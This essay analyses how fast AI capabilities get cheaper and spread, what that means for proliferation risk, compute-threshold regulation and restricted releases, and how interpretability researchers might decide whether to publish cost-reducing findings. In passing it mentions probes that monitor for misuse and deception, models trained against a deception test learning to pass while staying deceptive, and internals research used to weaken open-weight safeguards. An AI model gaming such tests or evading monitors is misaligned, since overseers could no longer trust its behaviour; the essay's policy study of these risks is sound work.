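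Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, measures catch-up progress more directly. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several score levels, he identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell each year. The median rate was 16x per year. A weighted mean, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

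The rates for individual capability levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x. The highest rate is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with much less compute. Scher agrees that nobody improved the methods that much in a week.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results. Many people believe that the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make the models look easy to catch up with. Scher reran the analysis without either model and got a weighted mean of 44x and the same median of 16x. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he thought the mean had changed a lot given that the change came mostly from one model.

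His other criticisms are harder to answer. The results vary so widely that they probably depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. Developers of newer models may also have trained more specifically for the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models reach a given score with less training compute partly because they use more compute on each answer.

One of Scher's own examples illustrates this last problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with an eleventh of the training compute. But it generated so many more tokens that running the whole index on it cost about $38, roughly 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

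Scher forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x. Shah's forecast of the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model a year later implied a fall of about 13x. He expected real catch-up to be slower than such benchmark figures suggest, but agreed that 3x was too low. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is 10x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. I am not confident in any single number, but for people who can learn from existing models, a rate of about 10x to 20x seems more likely than either end of the range.

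### The price of using a model

Someone who only wants to use a capability pays for inference, so the price of inference matters more to them than the cost of training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks on many models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They estimated how fast the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table shows the annual fall in price.

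| | All such models | 90% interval | Open-weight only | Open-weight, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32.2x | too few models | too few models |

Prices for open-weight models help separate technical progress from competition, because anyone can host these models, so providers can't easily charge much more than the computing costs. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining price drop of about 3x a year to better algorithms, which they define to include better training data and distillation.

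This 3x depends heavily on the choice of models. With every open-weight model in the GPQA sample included, the price fell by only 1.2x a year, and after the hardware adjustment it rose slightly. The 3x therefore describes the best deals available, which is reasonable for estimating what a careful buyer can get, but not for describing models in general. The software estimate is also compatible with no progress.

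Prices fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones, by 31x a year in the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7x a year in the lowest. Meanwhile, the cost of setting a new record rose by 3x to 18x a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Earlier studies reported price falls of 9x to 900x a year, but they mostly used the price per token, which leaves out the growing number of tokens per answer.

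### The lag of open-weight models

Another measure of how fast capability spreads is how long it takes for a model anyone can download to match an earlier leader. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind closed models from January to May 2026. The lag had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so by this measure capability was not spreading faster.

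The four-month lag depends on a lenient rule, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. Both would make the real gap larger than these estimates.

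Government tests give similar or longer lags. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed models in computer security. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind across a broader set of tests. Newer open models do not necessarily narrow the gap. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on security tasks.

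The lag can be short even if training is still expensive, because once one company pays for a large training run and publishes the resulting model, others can get the same capability without paying for training. They still need hardware to run it, but a 2x reduction in training costs makes no difference to them.

### What drives the fall in cost

Leaked or stolen weights spread capability as published ones do, but without the developer's consent. The thief pays nothing for training, whatever methods the developer used. Nobody can predict this kind of spread from a trend line, because one theft could suddenly give a new group a frontier model.

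For companies that train their own models, distillation is probably the most important advantage that followers have over leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways in which such companies might make up the difference:

- *Inventing better methods.* Leading labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more, so this probably favours them.
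- *Copying the leaders' methods.* A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But leaders can copy followers too, especially when followers publish their work.
- *Training on the leaders' outputs.* This helps followers much more than leaders, and Epoch AI guesses that it saves several times the compute for broad capabilities. The saving can be far larger on a narrow benchmark.

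Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the student model's size limits what it can learn. R1 scores 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics test, its 32-billion-parameter student scores 72.6 percent, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scores only 28.9 percent.

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) that distillation is also the main reason inference costs fall 3x a year. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too. A small model can then reach a score that once required a large one, even without a more efficient way to run either model. On this view, much of the fall in the cost of old capabilities is a by-product of spending on frontier models.

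*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the 3x for pretraining and the 3x for inference as consistent measurements of progress in efficiency, but Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence. He attributes the pretraining figure mostly to transformers and better-proportioned training runs, whose advantage grows as budgets rise, and estimates that other improvements to the learning algorithm have added less than 10x since 2018.

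Byrnes does not measure distillation's share, and he says that he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model. Prices have fallen faster for strong models, which fits his account, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible cause. For training, however, Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Distillation is therefore probably a main cause of cheaper inference, but it may not explain all of the fall in training compute.

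Byrnes also breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model at GPT-2's level. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, it costs $73 to train nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. He suggests that this 600-fold fall might consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering optimizations and 8x from better data. These are guesses that he chose to fit the total, but they show how several ordinary improvements could multiply to a large one. Overall, the cost fell by about 2.5x a year, which is far below Scher's figures even though it includes savings from hardware.

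Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 to separate progress shared across the field from differences between developers and between individual models. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period. But the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. At the frontier, however, growth in compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance.

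The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into the pruned version. As with DistilBERT, the compute figure appears to leave out the compute used to train the original model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs, yet Mertens and colleagues find the largest efficiency gains well below the frontier. Both can be true if new architectures help the biggest budgets most, while distillation and carefully chosen data help small models catch up.

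### What one finding adds

None of these studies isolates interpretability's share of the fall in cost, and nobody appears to have published an estimate. Any contribution it made is included in the studies' figures for algorithmic progress. We can still calculate how much difference a finding of a given size would make.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train and a group can afford $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the group has to wait log 100/log *r* years. A one-time cut in the cost by a factor of *s* shortens the wait by log *s*/log *r* years. The table shows the effect of a finding that halves the cost (*s* = 2).

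| Annual fall in cost | Wait without the finding | Wait with it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 50.3 months (4.2 years) | 42.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 16x | 19.9 months (1.7 years) | 16.9 months | 3.0 months |
| 60x | 13.5 months (1.1 years) | 11.5 months | 2.0 months |

The faster capability spreads anyway, the less time one finding saves. The time saved is 15 percent of the wait in every row, because log 2/log 100 doesn't depend on the rate.

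Scher's and Ho's rates measure compute, not dollars, so training costs estimated from them leave out cheaper hardware. Computation per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. Combining this with the 3x rate shortens the wait from 4.2 to 3.4 years and reduces the time gained from 7.6 to 6.1 months. The results for the faster rates change little.

A 2x saving in training is also larger than the clearest measured example, Hyena's 18 percent reduction in operations. If Hyena's saving held at every scale, which is doubtful, the $1 million model would arrive about two months sooner if costs fall 3x a year, and about 18 days sooner if they fall 60x a year.

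Most of the other savings that interpretability has contributed to are in running models, so the relevant rate is the fall in inference prices. When prices fall 5x to 10x a year, halving the cost of an answer is equivalent to 3.6 to 5.2 months of price declines. In the GPQA data, it is equivalent to 2.4 months for the strongest models, whose prices fell 31x a year, and nearly 16 months for the weakest, whose prices fell 1.7x a year. A compression method could therefore matter most for modest capabilities that are no longer getting cheaper quickly, provided it works on the models people use for them.

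### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the finding as a single saving, but a research programme that kept producing savings could matter much more than any one of its papers. If interpretability produced a new 2x saving every year on top of a 3x trend, the cost would fall 6x a year and the wait would drop from 4.2 to 2.6 years, a gain of more than 19 months.

Savings may not keep coming at that pace. Byrnes argues that optimizations of a particular system always reach a ceiling. For example, quantization can't go below one bit per number, so it can shrink a 4-bit model at most fourfold. Savings also overlap, so multiplying them exaggerates the total. And if other researchers would have found the same method three months later, the finding brings the saving forward by only three months.

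More seriously, the calculation assumes that costs will keep falling without the finding. Suppose general methods can bring the $100 million capability down to $2 million and no further. A 2x saving that relies on understanding the model's internals would then decide whether the group can ever afford it, and counting the months gained would miss this. Trend lines can't rule out this case because they describe only past declines in cost.

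None of the known cases clearly required interpretability, because researchers could probably have found both the weakness that led to H3 and the outliers that disrupt quantization without it. Bushnaq's hypothetical handwritten language model would be a much stronger candidate, but nobody is close to writing one.

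## Whether wider access is a separate risk, and what that means for publishing

Even if every premise of the bitter lesson reply is true, and no interpretability finding ever raises peak capability, a finding could still give a smaller group a capability some months early. How much harm follows depends on who is in the group, what they do with the capability, and how well everyone else has prepared by then, not on whether the best model has improved.

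### Why the number of holders matters

Wider access can raise risk even if peak capability stays the same. In a simple model, *N* actors have a dangerous capability, and each has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, the probability of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 0.1 percent, that probability is 0.5 percent with five actors and 99.3 percent with 5,000.

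Holders also differ in how careful they are. If five companies each have a risk of 0.01 percent, their combined risk is 0.05 percent. Adding a sixth actor with a risk of 5 percent raises the total about a hundredfold, and nearly all of it comes from that actor. A developer can choose its customers, but when the cost of a capability falls, anyone who can pay for it can get it. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out any good the holders do, including defending other people.

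Pilz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formula. As more actors become able to train models with a dangerous capability, coordination gets harder and accidents and misuse become more likely, even if the leaders behave perfectly. Suppose a leading developer correctly judges that one of its models is uncontrollable and never deploys it. The cost of building such a model keeps falling, so the risk grows that someone else will build and use one.

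An agreement to pause has the same weakness. Pilz and colleagues expect a pause among developers to work only while few actors can reach the dangerous level. The longer it lasts, the more actors can reach that level and break the pause. A successful pause stops the frontier from advancing, but the risk from wider access keeps growing.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology didn't develop that way,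 but the cost of a fixed AI capability does keep falling, and a finding that reduces costs makes it fall faster.

Some dangerous capabilities were never expensive. Pilz and colleagues point out that specialised biological models could help someone develop a weapon, and that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. Many groups can already afford training runs of that size, so a finding that makes large language models cheaper does little to widen access to these capabilities.

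### What happens to rules based on compute

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains why regulators have relied so much on compute. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so regulators have few companies to watch. The size of a run gives some idea of what a model will be able to do before its training is finished. Chips are also physical objects that governments can find and count.

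A finding that reduces the compute needed to train a model weakens regulation based on compute thresholds. Suppose a model with some dangerous capability needs 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. If the finding cuts the compute needed to a third, the same capability needs about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. Kembery notes that the developer of a model below the threshold decides for itself whether the model is safe to release, unless a scientific panel steps in.

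Regulators could lower the threshold as training gets cheaper, but the rule would then gradually cover many small developers and harmless models, and regulators would no longer have only a few companies to watch. To track only the most advanced models, they would have to raise the threshold, and they can't do both with a single threshold. Kembery thinks it is unclear what evidence and procedures regulators would use to adjust one.

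Compression causes a different problem because it changes where people can run a model. The original model's training compute is unchanged, so a threshold still applies to that model. A few cloud providers own much of the world's AI compute, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that these providers could check who their customers are and shut down harmful uses. Their example is Amazon's cloud business, which stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. No provider can do this if a model fits on a graphics card at home. DuoAttention had that kind of effect on Llama-2-7B, although that model is far too weak to be a concern.

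Both cost and access to the weights matter. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and ban users, but once it publishes the weights, it can't do either to people who run their own copies. Researchers have also used findings about models' internals to weaken the safeguards in open-weight models.

Rules based on compute are still useful at the frontier. Export controls on chips won't stop anyone from putting eight processors in a basement, as Toner says, but they can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of the largest developers to address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

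### Restricted releases in 2026

AI companies now decide separately what to build and who may use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, to a group of technology and security companies instead of releasing it generally (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners and describes the aim as giving defenders a head start.

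According to the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic also warned that such capabilities would soon spread, potentially to actors not committed to using them safely. It was restricting a capability that already existed, and it expected the restriction to work only for a while.

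OpenAI at first allowed wider access. According to Neowin, it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for defensive security work, to thousands of developers, while only a few companies had access to Mythos. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure.

In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with different levels of access to the same model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews code and fixes flaws but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the advanced features at first, and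 OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later.

These decisions are fairly good evidence that developers regard access as a separate risk. Safety may not be their only motive, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue. The restrictions depend on the developer's control of its own servers. They stop protecting anyone once an unrestricted model of similar ability is available, and in AISI's security tests open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. A finding that helps open-weight models catch up would shorten the head start these companies are trying to give defenders.

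### Reasons to accept wider access

Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading companies could protect everyone else by using their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models do. Even near a performance ceiling, where the lead in quality shrinks, a company with far more compute can run many more copies of its model for defence.

Defending against AI misuse depends on people outside the AI companies. Pilz and colleagues note that defensive systems might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a human, which creates new risks. Protecting people from AI-written manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. A hospital remains exposed to a known software flaw until someone installs the patch.

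Another objection is that capabilities will spread whatever researchers publish. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing in 2026 for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that trying to stop the spread delays it by a few months at most, because competitors can match leading models within that time. They would instead work on *resilience*, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, by testing the defences of schools and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

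Kapoor and Narayanan have a good historical example in the automated tools that, for years, have found software vulnerabilities at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing than attackers did, and the tools became a standard part of defenders' work. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim such changes are painless. When computer viruses first spread through networks, teenagers were able to take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

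Even if a capability is certain to spread, a finding that makes it spread sooner can do harm if defenders needed the extra time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that if a country relies mainly on keeping capabilities scarce, a single breakthrough in cheaper training could cause instability. Their argument is a strong reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that cost-reducing findings are harmless before that preparation is done.

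Restricting access can also concentrate power. Toner describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. She thinks such a regime would become more invasive and less effective as capabilities got cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would end up deciding which research people may share. They recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

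The model with *N* holders is incomplete because it treats each additional holder only as a source of danger. A capability that one company or government controls alone can be dangerous too, and wider access has benefits. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small groups to find a broader range of uses than companies do, and Kembery notes that a model running on someone's own device can keep their data private. It may be best for everyone to have a harmless or mainly protective capability, but the best number of holders for help with making a pathogen is probably very small.

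Finally, interpretability can also reduce the compute that safety checks need. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. A simple probe on a layer with 8,192 activations adds about 16,000, because it multiplies each activation by a number and sums the results. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters would need 16 billion operations to read the same token, about a million times as many as the probe.

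Prasad and colleagues measured a much smaller saving, about ninetyfold, from using probes instead of Gemini to judge false claims. Developers also use probes to look for misuse. According to an unofficial digest of the Mythos system card, also called *Project Glasswing*, probes monitor the model's approved users for misuse without blocking their requests.

Monitoring with probes takes little compute, but it mostly protects models that a careful company hosts. Someone who runs their own copy can leave the probe out, and the least careful holders are the most likely to do so. Reducing the compute that monitoring needs therefore makes it safer to give many people access through a company's servers, but does little to reduce the risk from stolen or openly published weights.

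### Attack, defence and time to prepare

People on both sides of this disagreement could agree about a particular capability if they knew whether it helps attackers or defenders more. In software, one defender can find a flaw and write a patch that protects every user who installs it. Biology may be much worse for defenders. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, even a very capable protein model can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one, so the leaders' technical advantage would offer little protection.

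The balance also depends on how long defenders have. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the *critical period*. Toner calls it an *adaptation buffer*. If it lasts *B* months and defenders need *D* months, people are exposed for *D* − *B* months when *D* is greater than *B*, and aren't exposed otherwise.

Suppose a finding makes a capability widely available three months sooner, and defenders need eight months to prepare. If they would have had twelve months, they now have nine and still finish in time. If they would have had only six, they now have three, and the exposed period grows from two months to five. If no defence exists, the finding adds three months of exposure. A cheaper tool may also help defenders finish sooner, and if it saves them as much time as the attackers gain, the exposed period stays the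 same.

Estimates of the buffer differ because they refer to different kinds of access. Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap between leading models and publicly available ones is at most a few months. Toner says it often takes a couple of years before something that once needed a world-class computing cluster will run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. A large open-weight model may appear after six months, but a criminal without serious hardware has to wait for a smaller one or rent computers from a provider. Findings that lower training costs mainly shorten the wait for the large open-weight model, while compression shortens the wait for a version that runs at home.

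Defenders can also use their time better. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring diseases more closely, and teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm from a given level of spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. Delay can still be useful alongside these measures. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz think it may sometimes be rational for governments to delay the spread, for instance by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Toner also supports limited efforts to delay it, but opposes trying to prevent it indefinitely.

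### Choices for a researcher with a finding

A researcher with a new finding can publish it, delay publication, share it with a few people, or stop working on it. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case, weighing how much the work helps safety against how much it could help capabilities. They propose sharing work with high capability potential first with a small number of trusted people and organisations, and making the rest widely available.

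From least to most public, a researcher can send a private document to colleagues, post on a forum where many readers care about safety, put the paper on a public preprint server, or submit it to a major conference. Most of the direct benefit for safety comes from a fairly small community, so a forum post may achieve most of it without attracting as many capability researchers. But posts sometimes spread much further than their authors expect, and nobody can take a finding back once other people have copied it.

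Hobbhahn and Chan consider fundamental insights the riskiest, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. They consider probes and other detection tools safer, and finding another circuit of a familiar kind very low risk. This ranking makes sense for findings that might advance the frontier. It works less well for findings that make existing models cheaper to run, because a routine measurement of which attention heads need old tokens can save a lot of memory without offering any deep insight.

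If developers train models against a published test for deception, the models may learn to pass it while remaining deceptive. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore suggest keeping some safety tests in reserve, although they consider this problem much less important than gains in capability.

The researchers who contributed opinions to the post disagree about secrecy. Neel Nanda cares more about which research people choose to do than about whether they publish it. He wants a large field that values scientific understanding, and he strongly opposes secrecy and paralysis. He still recommends asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. He thinks that if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

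Stephen Casper agrees that it is often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish, since secret work can still leak or inspire copies. When people take on risky work, he wants them to have no financial stake in the result. He also thinks it may be especially important to publish techniques that make models more interpretable but less capable. Some of these techniques can still make models cheaper to run.

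Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prefer a large interpretability community that shares everything internally and nothing outside. Its members would promise not to use their results to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely. He describes this as what he would do with "magic coordination powers", so it is more an ideal than advice to a single researcher. Lucius Bushnaq proposes practical steps in that direction, such as confidentiality agreements and stronger norms about secrecy. He wants the field to set these up before anyone has a dangerous finding, because building trust between organisations later could take valuable time.

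Secrecy has serious drawbacks. Outsiders can't find mistakes in work they haven't seen, and newcomers rarely belong to the groups that share documents privately. Academics also need publications for their careers. One commenter under the post, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, argues that many academics will publish either safety work or capability work, and that it would be better to recruit them for safety. Another points out that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publishing interpretability research speeds up interpretability more than capabilities.

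James Payor, another commenter, thinks people overestimate the benefits of publishing. He worries that when researchers understand a network better, someone else will use that understanding to scale it up or quantize it. Under the definitions used here, quantizing it is cost-reducing, while scaling it up may be frontier-advancing. A researcher needs to know which effect is likely before choosing whom to tell about a finding.

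Sharing a finding only with a trusted group can also backfire if the group includes a leading AI company, which might keep an efficiency gain to itself. That outcome is safer if the main worry is misuse by people with little money, but worse if the worry is a race at the frontier or too much power in a few companies. For a finding that could help criminals, it may make more sense to tell the people who maintain vulnerable software. Delaying publication helps only if nobody else is about to publish the same thing and defenders use the extra time.

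### An invented cache finding, assessed

The finding, measurements and circumstances in this example are invented. The rates of price decline and training growth are within the ranges discussed in earlier sections.

A university researcher is studying how a new open-weight model handles contradictions in long documents, hoping to catch deception. She finds that the model never attends to half of the entries in its key-value cache after the paragraph they came from, and she trains a probe to identify them. She reports in her draft that dropping these entries and storing the rest in 4 bits makes the cache eight times smaller, with no measurable loss in retrieval, programming or reasoning.

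The same model is good at searching large programs for security flaws. A thorough search costs more than most criminals can pay, but the price is falling by a factor of five each year. At that rate, most criminals will be able to afford one in eight months. The people who maintain the programs need six months to search them and distribute patches.

The finding is cost-reducing because it makes an existing model cheaper to run. It doesn't require a stronger model or improve the existing model's answers.

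The parameters take up 40 gigabytes, and the ordinary cache for a long input takes up 80. Anyone can already shrink the cache to 20 gigabytes by storing it at 4 bits per value, and the finding halves that to 10. The finding therefore reduces total memory from 60 gigabytes to 50, a factor of 1.2, although the draft reports an eightfold reduction. This calculation assumes that the price of a search falls in proportion to memory.

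A leading lab could use the method when its models write attempts during reinforcement learning. If writing attempts is 70 percent of the cost of that stage, the method makes the writing 1.1 times as fast, and the stage uses half of the training budget, the lab saves about 3.2 percent of the budget, for a compute multiplier of 1.033. If the largest budgets grow fivefold a year, that equals about a week of growth. There may be no gain if dropping cache entries harms learning on the hardest problems, as the compressed caches did in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

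If prices fall 5x a year, a 1.2x saving brings access forward by 12 × log 1.2/log 5, or 1.4 months. Criminals can then afford a search after 6.6 months instead of 8. The patches are ready after 6 months, so publication doesn't expose anyone, but the margin is only about two and a half weeks.

The probe also shows which earlier passages an answer relied on. Auditors who use it catch 80 percent of the deceptive answers in a test set, up from 60 percent, with the same number of false alarms. Companies that host the model can use the probe immediately, but it doesn't help against people who run their own copy.

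She should publish the whole finding. Auditors gain a useful tool and other researchers can check the result, while frontier capability advances by a week at most and the patches still arrive in time. She should also tell the software maintainers beforehand, which takes almost no effort and may help them start patching sooner.

The decision depends most on the counterfactual saving. The table keeps the eight-month estimate but assumes that storing the cache in 4 bits damages this particular model's answers, so people have been using the full 16-bit cache.

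| | 4-bit cache works | 4-bit cache doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Memory without the finding | 60 GB | 120 GB |
| Memory with the finding | 50 GB | 80 GB |
| Counterfactual saving | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| Earlier access | 1.4 months | 3.0 months |
| Criminals can afford a search after | 6.6 months | 5.0 months |
| Exposed period before the patches are ready | none | 1 month |

Even without her finding, criminals could afford a search two months after the patches, so any saving above about 1.3x would let them afford one before the patches are in place. With a saving of 1.5x, she should share the finding privately with the maintainers and with auditors at the companies that host the model, then publish it after six months. She can't safely publish even the probe earlier, because it identifies the entries to drop. But if a rival group is likely to publish the same method within four months, criminals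 will be able to afford a search after five months whatever she does. She should then publish at once, because waiting would protect nobody.
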